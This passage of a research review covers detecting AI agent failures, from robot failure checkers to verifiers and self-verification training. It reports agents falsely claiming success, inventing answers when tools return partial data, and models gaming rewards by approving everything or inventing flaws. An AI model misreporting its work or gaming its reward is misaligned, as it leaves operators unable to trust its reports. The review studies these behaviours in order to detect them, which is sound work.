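| Mahalanobis distance on the policy's vectors | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Consistency between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which LLMD uses, was slightly better than SAFE on familiar tasks and much worse on new ones. The consistency check, which is similar to ACC and needs no failure examples, did equally well on familiar and new tasks, but was about six points behind SAFE on the new ones.

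These results favour collecting failures if the robot will face new tasks, but they don't settle whether SAFE is better than VLA-FAIL. Seligmann and colleagues improved on both basic measures but did not compare VLA-FAIL with SAFE. They also tested policies on tasks the policies had been trained on, sometimes with altered scenes, so it is unclear how well VLA-FAIL would work on new tasks. SAFE is harder to move to a different policy, because its network learns from one policy's internal vectors and would need examples of the new policy's failures. VLA-FAIL would need only a pass over the new policy's training data and some successful runs.

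A separate judge can be used on a new robot without access to the policy, but the evidence that failure training helps it there is mixed. Training raised the accuracy of Guardian's starting model by about 10 to 13 points on the three unseen benchmarks. I-FailSense only matched a larger model without failure training, even though its own training included some real recordings, and RoboJev did no better than its starting model. One possible reason is that RoboJev's starting model was already a strong judge and had less to gain. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference, since RoboJev had more than Guardian.

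### Connecting a detector to a robot

Pacaud and colleagues also tested whether Guardian helps a robot complete more tasks. They attached it to an existing system in which a language model plans the subtasks and a separate policy carries them out. Guardian checked each plan and each subtask. After a failure, it passed its reasoning to the planner as a hint, and the robot could retry up to three times.

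In simulation, the robot completed 45% of its attempts at ten new tasks without a checker. It completed 54% with Guardian, a vision-language model trained to detect failures, and 49% when the same model was the checker but didn't have that training. Four of the nine percentage points gained therefore didn't depend on training the checker.

The difference was larger on a real robot arm, which had to put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. The table shows the total results for these three tasks. In half the attempts, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

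| Checker | Normal conditions | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model, without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, no written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Under normal conditions, the untrained checker made the robot perform worse, which Pacaud and colleagues attribute to the checker being poor at telling successes from failures. Phone agents seemed to tolerate false alarms fairly well, but a false alarm can make a robot repeat a subtask it has already completed and knock over the cup it has just stacked. Guardian raised the success rate from 57% to 73%, although a difference of ten attempts out of 60 could partly be luck.

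With interference, success rose from 15% to 63%, an increase far too large to be chance. Even the untrained checker helped a lot here, probably because so many attempts had failed that retrying was usually right. The robot without a checker never retried, and Pacaud and colleagues did not test one that retried at random or after every subtask. The trials therefore show that checking and retrying together help, and that a trained checker is better than an untrained one, but not how much of the gain comes from retrying alone.

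Guardian relies on the robot's existing planner and policy to choose a new action after a failure, whereas a system called FailSafe also learns to supply recovery actions. Neither Seligmann and colleagues nor Chen connected their detectors to a working robot. Chen warns that a policy trained on RoboJev's verdicts could learn to exploit RoboJev's mistakes, and that a robot using the verdicts to decide when to stop could stop too early.

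## Detecting false success in software agents

In a benchmark, a program can check a software agent's work by comparing, say, an airline's booking database with the correct final state. In real use, nobody has written down the correct state, so an operator has to judge from the agent's trajectory whether its confident final claim of success is true.

Advani measured how often such messages are false in two collections of recorded attempts. The first contains 9,876 attempts at Tau2-Bench tasks, in which models from eight families served simulated customers of an airline, an online shop and a phone company. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by checking their closing messages against two lists of phrases, one of completion claims, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and one of admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failure counts as a false success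 if its last message matches only the first list (616 cases) and as an honest failure if it matches only the second (753). The other 361 are ambiguous.

The rule is crude, since "has been" also matches "your request has been noted", but human reviewers confirmed 92 of 100 false successes. The false-success label applies whenever the task failed and the message sounded complete, even if the agent didn't claim work it never did. For example, an agent that cancelled the right flight, forgot the refund and reported only the cancellation would count.

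The second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. Here the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so the label doesn't depend on wording. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". When the other two failed a task, they wrote "success" 1,425 times and "fail" 454 times. They wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of those claims were false. But the models were old (GPT-4o was among the newest), so current agents may do much better.

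In the customer-service attempts, false success made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47–48% for the shop, but only 3% for the phone company. Advani hypothesizes that false claims were harder to sustain with the phone company's customers because they could check the state of their own phones, but only one service worked this way and its tasks also differed. False success also made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

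### What misled the judges

The obvious way to detect false success is to have another language model read the transcript. Advani tested five such judges on roughly 200 attempts, about half of them false successes and the rest real ones. The prompts included a plain question, a checklist, a turn-by-turn review, and versions that hid the closing message or everything the agent had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 when the closing message was hidden. GPT-4o ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, about the same as guessing.

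Confident language was part of the problem. Three of the judges rated failed attempts as more complete when they ended with a claim of completion than when they ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that based its ratings only on the outcome would have rated both kinds about equally.

But the closing message can be only part of the explanation, because hiding it didn't help much. Hiding it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Missing information doesn't fully explain the result either. When Advani added the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, to the plain question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.63. The judges apparently struggled to compare a long record of tool calls with a list of requirements. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier,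 so 0.65 may not be the limit for newer models.

The AppWorld test of judges is much less informative. Advani asked three judges whether the agent had completed its task, then scored how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in every case, so a perfect judge would always have answered "no" and scored 0.5. GPT-4o's best score of 0.54 therefore isn't evidence that it judges these attempts badly.

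### What the classifiers learned

Advani instead trained three small classifiers on attempts with known outcomes. Two of them, logistic regression and boosted trees, represent an attempt by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are frequent in that attempt but rare elsewhere. Logistic regression adds up a learned score for each word or pair, while boosted trees combine many small decision rules. The third classifier, DeBERTa, is a small language model. All three learned to separate false successes from real ones. The table gives their AUROCs on the customer-service attempts, given only the closing message.

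| Test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| A model not in the training data | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Tasks not in the training data | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained on the airline, tested on the shop, and the reverse | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The classifiers seem to transfer well to new models, but that test reuses the same tasks, so they can benefit from having learned which tasks often go wrong. The drop on new tasks suggests that they have learned some of this. Advani's most practical result, that flagging a tenth of attempts catches 72% of false successes, may also depend on this task-specific knowledge. The detection rates and precision reported at several thresholds imply an AUROC of about 0.9, which fits the random split better than the test on new tasks.

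Performance on a new service is poor at first, but labelled examples from that service can improve it. With 100 labelled attempts of each class, logistic regression improved from 0.69 to 0.83. Boosted trees got worse, probably because they overfitted the few examples.

Advani ran two tests to see whether the classifiers had learned more than surface wording. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and removing the whole closing message left an AUROC of 0.92. But both scores are close to those from the random split, where a classifier can recognise the task from the rest of the conversation, so neither test shows how well the classifiers would do on new tasks without that wording.

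There are also two shortcuts that have little to do with detecting failure:

- **The service.** Only 15 of the 616 false successes came from the phone company, compared with 44% of the real successes. A rule that flagged every airline and shop attempt and no phone attempt would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the pooled data without reading a word of the conversation.
- **The selection of examples.** Every false success has a closing message that matched the list of completion phrases and not the list of admissions. Advani did not filter the real successes this way. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by learning the filter.

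The first shortcut can't fully explain the results, since boosted trees also scored 0.83 on the judges' test set, which Advani balanced across services. In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which turned them into false successes. The boosted-tree classifier gave only 10 of the 50 a probability above one half. This suggests that the classifier doesn't just react to confident wording, but it also missed most of these false successes.

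The score of 0.95 on AppWorld tasks is limited in a different way, because the classifier's examples were all failed attempts. The classifier used the sequence of calls to the apps and learned, for example, that repeated reading without any changes often preceded a false claim of success. But it only separated false successes from honest failures, which an operator can already do by reading the status the agent wrote. An operator needs to know which of the attempts marked "success" really succeeded, and Advani did not test the AppWorld classifier on that.

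### Simple rules as a baseline

A failure detector can also use length as a shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran a Llama 3.1 agent 660 times on airline and shop tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. Only 64 attempts succeeded. Ranking the attempts by number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, and ranking them by transcript length gave 0.64. Transcripts of failed attempts tended to be longer for the airline (0.74) but slightly shorter for the shop (0.46).

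Their own detector applies a distance measure like the one in VLA-FAIL to the agent's internal activations and scores each attempt by its most unusual step. Its AUROC was 0.79, clearly better than predicting from length, but fell to 0.68 after they statistically removed the effect of length. On failures without any tool error, the AUROC was 0.62, only modestly better than guessing.

A detector that compared the text of an attempt with successful transcripts was less stable. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer. They did not rerun Advani's classifiers, but those also learned from conversations with simulated customers, so switching to real customers could affect them too.

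Omitted steps are particularly hard to detect. In 89% of the failures, the agent stopped too early but had done nothing that made the goal unreachable. For example, if a phone agent never taps Save, its trajectory contains no wrong tap. Detectors that look for repeated actions or unusual sequences of tools scored between 0.57 and 0.67, because an agent that stops early may do nothing unusual.

Omissions can also inflate the apparent accuracy of methods that locate the decisive error, because the score can mostly reflect the labelling convention. An omission has no decisive step, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On three sets of failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, while their activation detector found the labelled step only 12% to 53% of the time. On failures with a step that had demonstrably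 put the goal out of reach, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

In many of these omissions, the agent openly handed off to a human, which is an honest failure, so the figures don't directly measure false success. The warning about precision applies to both. With a 10% false alarm rate, a quarter of the activation detector's flags would be correct if 5% of attempts failed, but only 6% of its flags would be correct if 1% of attempts failed.

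### Looking at the environment before deciding

All of these detectors work from a finished record. Reading that record more carefully can help. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a verifier that ignores the agent's claim of success. It breaks the task into visible milestones, such as entering the right group chat, filling in the message and seeing confirmation that it was posted. It checks each section of the trajectory for these milestones and classifies the attempt as completed, partial, infeasible or failed. A second verifier judges single actions before the agent carries them out. The report gives no accuracy figure for either verifier, and neither can check a setting or saved file that never appeared on screen.

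Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that can go and look. It has two parts, a judge that they trained and a probe that they left unchanged:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, and writes three to five conditions for success.
2. It marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. One violation means failure, and success requires all of them to hold.
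3. If no condition is violated but some are unresolved, the probe opens the relevant app or menu and collects evidence. Its instructions forbid it to repair the agent's work.
4. The judge updates its verdict. It can call the probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

For the 7:00 alarm, the probe would open the alarm list. Deciding what to look for is harder in larger tasks, such as one that required speaker notes on every slide. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison that never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, since one was enough to prove failure.

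Training began with about 1,270 examples from a larger model, all of which had ended in a correct verdict. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If q is the chance that a verdict from the screenshots alone is right, its average reward is 1.7q − 0.7. Even if probing always led to the right verdict, it would earn more on average only when q is below about 82%. The reward trains the judge to probe when it is likely to be wrong and to save time otherwise. The judge gets only one try at each final state, because probing can change that state and a replay might not reproduce it.

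The next table shows how often each verifier agreed with programs that check the outcome. The trained judge learned only from OSWorld.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained (VeriCUA) | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

After training, a small model matched GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks. The probe's evidence was important because the trained judge's agreement fell to 74.1% when it had to rely on screenshots. On websites, training added only about one point. Wang and colleagues kept only attempts that gave the same outcome in six replays, which may have removed some of the harder cases.

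They then used the verifier's verdicts as the reward for training a computer-use agent. During this training, the prompted judge agreed with the outcome programs in 77.8% of cases and the trained one in 81.4%. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer real successes, as the false alarm rate fell from 10.0% to 4.6%. They don't report how often the trained judge accepted a failed attempt, but it was wrong in 18.6% of cases overall, so most of its errors must have been missed false successes. Both judges tried to use the probe in only about one case in twenty.

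The agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks in at least one of four attempts after training with the trained verifier and 45.7% after training with the prompted one, a difference of four tasks.

### Why running a check is not enough

Most coding agents can already inspect their environment by running commands, and most do. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, examined 3,600 attempts at 45 hard command-line tasks for Turing, a company that sells training and evaluation data. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of the attempts that passed and in 76.8% of those that failed. They also claimed success slightly more often when they failed (84.3%) than when they passed (80.6%).

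These figures show that an operator can't tell a good result from a bad one by whether the agent ran a check, but checking can still help. Suppose agents check 100 solutions, 70 of which are wrong, and they catch 40 of the errors and repair 20. The pass rate rises from 30% to 50%, yet 100% of both the passing and the failing attempts include a check. The comparison also doesn't account for what each check found. Turing chose the tasks for their difficulty and has a commercial interest in demand for better verification data, so independent evidence is important.

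Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, supply much of what is missing. They took ten agents' attempts at command-line tasks, found the first complete solution in each, and replayed the commands up to that point to run the official test on it. The figures below are averages over the ten agents.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first solution | 99.5% |
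| Check found a problem in a wrong solution (detection rate) | 61.4% |
| Solution was wrong when the check found a problem (precision) | 92.7% |
| Solution was right when the check found no problem | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired a problem it had detected | 49.4% |

A check is therefore strong evidence when it finds a problem but weak evidence when it doesn't. The rates imply that about 31% of first solutions were right, and a clean check raised that chance to 52%. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first solution and the final one, which suggests that checking and repair are useful. But there was no comparison group that skipped the checks, so some of this gain could come from the extra work alone.

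Asking agents to write more tests doesn't seem to help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of bugs fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents could still run a project's existing tests, so this measures the value of writing new ones, not of checking in general.

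Clean checks prove so little partly because the agent writes the check from the same understanding of the task as the solution. If it has misread the request, both can be wrong in the same way. Park attributes 38% of the failures to a misread problem. In another common failure, the agent checks something true but irrelevant. One agent had to keep a forecast's error below a stated limit. It confirmed that the file had 2,400 rows and no missing values, but never calculated the error. In all, 65% of the failures ended with the agent treating a check as passed and claiming success.

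Other studies of coding agents found the same pattern:

- *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents could get published research software running. In 102 failures the agent had stopped by itself, and in 60 of these it reported success. Some of the agents' checks tested the wrong target or were weaker than the official test.
- In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of coding agents' failed requests followed a clean test run by the agent.
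- *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages. Where attempts at the same stage had produced both results, 52.9% of those with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test were really correct.

An agent can also accept bad evidence before it has any reason to check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents confidently invented an answer in 6% to 26% of attempts with a faulty tool. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents usually admitted failure when a tool refused outright, but they invented answers in up to 38% of attempts when it returned partial data.

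A verifier like VeriCUA can reduce some of these errors because it collects its own evidence. It can still misread the task, since its judge also derives the conditions for success from the user's request. A separate model may misread the request differently from the agent, but it may also make the same mistake. Park suggested having a second model work out the requirements independently and search for counterexamples, but did not test either idea.

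## Rewarding a model for judging its own answers correctly

Luo and colleagues found that coding agents check nearly all of their solutions, but that about half of the solutions that pass the agent's own check are wrong. A trainer can target this weakness directly with reinforcement learning, by asking the model whether its answer is right and rewarding it for judging correctly instead of for answering correctly. The trainer must know the correct answer to score the judgement, so most of this research uses maths problems with reference answers.

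### Rewarding corrections

Researchers first rewarded models for correcting their answers, and later for judging them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition maths problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to answer again. Its second answers were less accurate than its first, as GPT-4's were in the 2023 experiments. The researchers then fine-tuned it on several kinds of examples. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

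| Fine-tuning data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Same, plus answers that were right both times | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, plus answers that were right both times | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

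The model did not learn to correct many more errors from any of these datasets. Where the second answer improved, it was mostly because the model had learned not to change right answers. In the last row, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

As fine-tuning went on, the model corrected more errors in a fixed set of first answers, but fewer in the new answers it was producing. This is direct evidence for training on the current model's mistakes, an approach that the RoTS experiments suggested but didn't test.

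Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore uses reinforcement learning on attempts the model generates during training. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that training can't improve the first answer and leave the second unchanged. The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than first answers before training and about 4.4 points more accurate afterward.

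SCoRe's reward doesn't require the model to recognise an error. A model earns the same bonus if it solves every problem again from scratch and happens to do better the second time.

### Rewarding the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, reward the verdict itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers 128 maths problems, eight times each.
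2. A program compares every answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The algorithm discards malformed and overlong answers, as well as problems that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest, it picks 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model sees each problem with the chosen answer and says whether the answer is right. It does this eight times per answer.
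5. A verdict earns a reward if it matches the label, and training makes the rewarded verdicts more probable.

The model gets no reward for solving problems. As in Dong and colleagues' method, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Here, the group is the eight verdicts on one answer.

Suppose the model judges a wrong answer eight times and correctly labels it wrong only twice. If a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a mistaken one gets 0, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each mistaken one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. If six of the eight verdicts were correct instead, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, and each mistaken one would have −1.73. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from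 that answer, even if all eight are mistaken.

The balance in step 3 serves the same purpose as in other failure-detection training sets. A model that approves every answer earns a reward only half the time, even late in training, when most of its answers may be right.

A trainer could use the same loop for the alarm task. The phone agent would attempt it several times, the phone's records would show which attempts left a working 7:00 alarm, and the agent would earn a reward for correctly saying whether it had set the alarm. But Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm only on mathematics.

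### What verification practice does to solving

They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 for 1,000 steps, either only to solve problems or only to verify answers. The next table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and average answer length in tokens. The last column gives results for models whose training alternated between solving and verifying.

| Model size | Solving only | Verifying only | Alternating |
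|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models that were never rewarded for right answers solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for right answers, and their answers were shorter. At 7 billion parameters, they used about a quarter as many tokens.

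As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model judges an answer without seeing the reasoning that led to it. To decide whether 42 is right, it more or less has to solve the problem and compare. Practice at verifying is therefore partly practice at solving, and it uses labels from the same reference answers. The same number of training steps also doesn't mean the same amount of computation, because the model has to produce about a thousand answers before each round of verdicts.

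The six-benchmark averages leave out the models as they were before training, so matching solving practice may be a low bar. Another test suggests that solving practice helped the smallest model little. The model answered each problem 32 times, and its most common answer counted. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after verification practice. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems, it was 3.3% before training, 0% after solving practice and 3.3% after verification practice, a difference of one problem. If neither kind of training changed the model's solving much, the short answers may show only that verification practice didn't change how it solves problems, while solving practice made it wordier.

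Chen and colleagues explain the short answers differently. They think the verify-only models recognise when a solution is going wrong, and so write fewer checks that change nothing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 cut short solutions to 1,545 problems and insert mistakes, then asked the models to continue. The verify-only model reached the right answer clearly more often than the others. This supports their explanation, but only for planted mistakes, which are easier to notice than a model's own.

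At 7 billion parameters, the two models' results are "comparable" only on average. The verify-only model did better on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) and AIME 2024 (19.4% against 16.3%), but worse on AMC, another competition (59.7% against 65.3%), and AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to about two problems and is weak evidence that solving practice is better for hard problems.

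### Is there an asymmetry?

Chen and colleagues' central claim is that practice at verifying improves solving, but practice at solving doesn't improve verifying. The table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Before training | After solving practice | After verification practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
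| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The claim fits the two smaller models, but the asymmetry nearly disappears at 7 billion parameters, where solving practice added 4.4 points and verification practice added 5.0. Three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a large asymmetry in bigger models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so part of its huge gain may have come from learning to give a usable verdict at all.

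These figures also measure only overall accuracy at judging another model's solutions. They don't show how many errors a model catches or how many correct solutions it rejects, and a model may judge another model's solutions better than its own. Chen and colleagues also tracked how well the smallest model judged its own answers during training, and training it to solve problems didn't improve that either.

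The most useful result may be the alternating schedule, which doesn't depend on the asymmetry. The model alternates between practising solving for a number of steps and judging the answers it has just produced. At 7 billion parameters, this beat solving practice alone by 1.4 points and removed most of the loss on AIME 2025 (17.7%). A schedule with 400 steps of verifying followed by 600 of solving gave 38.7%, and combining both rewards within every step gave 37.2%, less than solving practice alone. The gains are small, and at 3 billion parameters alternating was no better than verifying alone. The table of verification accuracy doesn't include the models trained on mixed schedules, so it's unclear how much of their checking skill they keep after solving practice.

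### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The asymmetry looks different again when researchers distinguish outcome checking, in which a model sees only the final answer, from step checking, in which it also sees the full reasoning. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in five areas, separately or together. None of the training rewarded the models for judging answers. Each resulting model then judged its own attempts at maths, coding, science and instruction-following tasks in both ways.

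| Training | Outcome checking | Step checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Then maths | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Then coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Then science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Then instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Then tool use as an agent | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Then all five areas together | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Separate models, weights merged | 80.6 | 82.3 |

Across the models, better solvers tended to score higher on outcome checking (a correlation of 0.63) and lower on step checking (−0.53). This suggests that practice at solving problems helps a model judge its final answers, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim, but can make it worse at judging its reasoning.

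However, the positive correlation may be partly an artefact, because each model judged its own attempts. A better solver had fewer errors to catch and could score well just by approving its answers. If the scores are the share of correct verdicts, this effect is large. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model solved 56.0% of the problems and scored 72.9 on outcome checking, about 17 points more than it would have got by approving every answer. After maths training it solved 77.7% and scored 81.2, only 3.5 points more than by approving every answer, so the rise in its score was not due to it becoming much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

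The collapse of step checking in the model trained on all five areas is also hard to interpret. Its worst score was 27.5, on instruction following. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the collapse to the judge reading a sensible plan, such as an intention to write exactly three bullet points, and approving the answer without noticing that it doesn't follow the plan. That can happen, but this model followed the instructions in about 94% of cases, so a judge that approved too readily would have scored around 94. A score of 27.5 suggests that the model rejected most of its good answers or failed to give a usable verdict.

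The tool-use row is the most encouraging for agents. The agent-trained model was the best step checker on all four kinds of task, although it had practised only on simulated workplace tasks. The researchers attribute this to the training, which requires the model to keep judging what its tools return. The model's own accuracy on AIME 2024 had hardly changed (57.6%), so an easier mix of attempts can't explain much of the result. However, most of the gain over the fine-tuned model came from instruction following, where the score rose from 72.3 to 88.5, and none of the four tests involved judging an agent's actions. The result also comes from only one model and needs repeating.

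### Verdict rewards in large models

The models described so far are all small. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward in a large model that writes mathematical proofs. Proofs have no reference answer to compare with, so experts first graded a sample of them as complete (1), sound but with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). The researchers then trained a verifier to report a proof's flaws and predict its grade. However, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low grade but inventing the flaw. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. Adding its feedback to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the grades stayed equally accurate.

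When they asked the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work as well, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the assessment part of its reward:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-assessment

The accuracy term is 1 minus the difference between the model's own grade and the verifier's. If the written assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards come out like this:

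| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always receives more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but always less than for a correct proof. This encourages it to find and fix its errors before it finishes, without giving it an incentive to fail on purpose.

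The model's self-grades seem to be informative. Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent series of revisions on each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proofs the model graded highest were much better than average. But their own verifier scored the proofs, and they had trained the model to agree with it, so the two may miss the same errors. Human experts did mark the competition results, which include solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Those results relied on a very large search with dozens of checks per proof, and the experiments don't isolate what the self-assessment reward contributed.

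Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to testing this approach in a large agent. The model has 560 billion parameters and learned to use tools in more than 20 domains. When it stops getting better at solving tasks, training switches to a phase in which it judges its own attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. Meituan also makes the influence of these verdicts depend on the quality of the attempts, so that the model can't gain from easy verdicts on poor work. According to the report, this speeds up training and improves the model's results.

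It gives no figures for either effect, however, and no measure of how well the model judges its attempts. It also isn't independent support, since three of the researchers on the Chen paper work at Meituan. It shows that a company found the method practical at this scale, but how much the method benefits agents is still unknown.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

All of these methods use something outside the model to decide whether a verdict is correct. Using the model's own verdict as the reward for its answers would remove the need for references or a separate verifier, but *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong.

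They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model turns each instruction into a checklist. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel" becomes three yes-or-no questions, and an answer that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3. For evaluation, they used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

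Command R7B's IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps when it answered the checklist questions about its own work and training updated it as both writer and judge. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge ends up approving almost every checklist item.

A simple example shows why the training drifts this way. Suppose a model writes a good answer 60% of the time, and approves 90% of its good answers and 30% of its bad ones. Its average reward is

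0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

The reward rises to 0.72 if the model learns to write good answers 70% of the time, but it rises to 1 if the model instead learns to approve everything, even if its answers don't improve. Both changes happen in the same weights, and the reward doesn't favour the harder one, which is improving the answers. Dash and colleagues add that the model is likely to be overconfident when judging the answers it writes most easily, so it is least likely to catch the errors it makes most often.

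A frozen judge doesn't have the first problem. With an unchanging copy of the starting model as the judge, accuracy was 73.8% after 200 steps, so training neither helped nor hurt. A frozen judge can also improve the model without being very accurate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, caught about 72% of unmet requirements with 13% false alarms, and training on its verdicts for 500 steps raised accuracy to 84.2%. Training with a rule-based program that checked the requirements exactly raised it to 88.9%.

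For trainers who still want a single model to do both jobs, Dash and colleagues propose a remedy with several parts:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges every checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Practice with known labels.** The model also earns rewards for correct verdicts on a fixed set of examples whose labels are known, much as in Chen and colleagues' algorithm.
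- **Practice on recent answers.** The training adds items from the model's latest answers if the votes are clear enough. With eight votes, six or more in favour label an item as met, three or fewer label it as unmet, and the algorithm leaves out anything in between.
- **A penalty for stray approvals.** If an answer fails its checklist as a whole, training makes the individual votes in its favour less probable.

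The full objective combines the three kinds of training:

objective = reward for answers + λ₁ × reward for correct verdicts − λ₂ × approvals of items in failed answers

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the last two terms count. The table shows IFEval accuracy after 100 steps.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three votes, λ₂ = 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Known labels, three votes, λ₂ = 0.1 | 75.6% |
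| Same, plus recent answers | 76.3% |
| Same, with eight votes | 77.0% |

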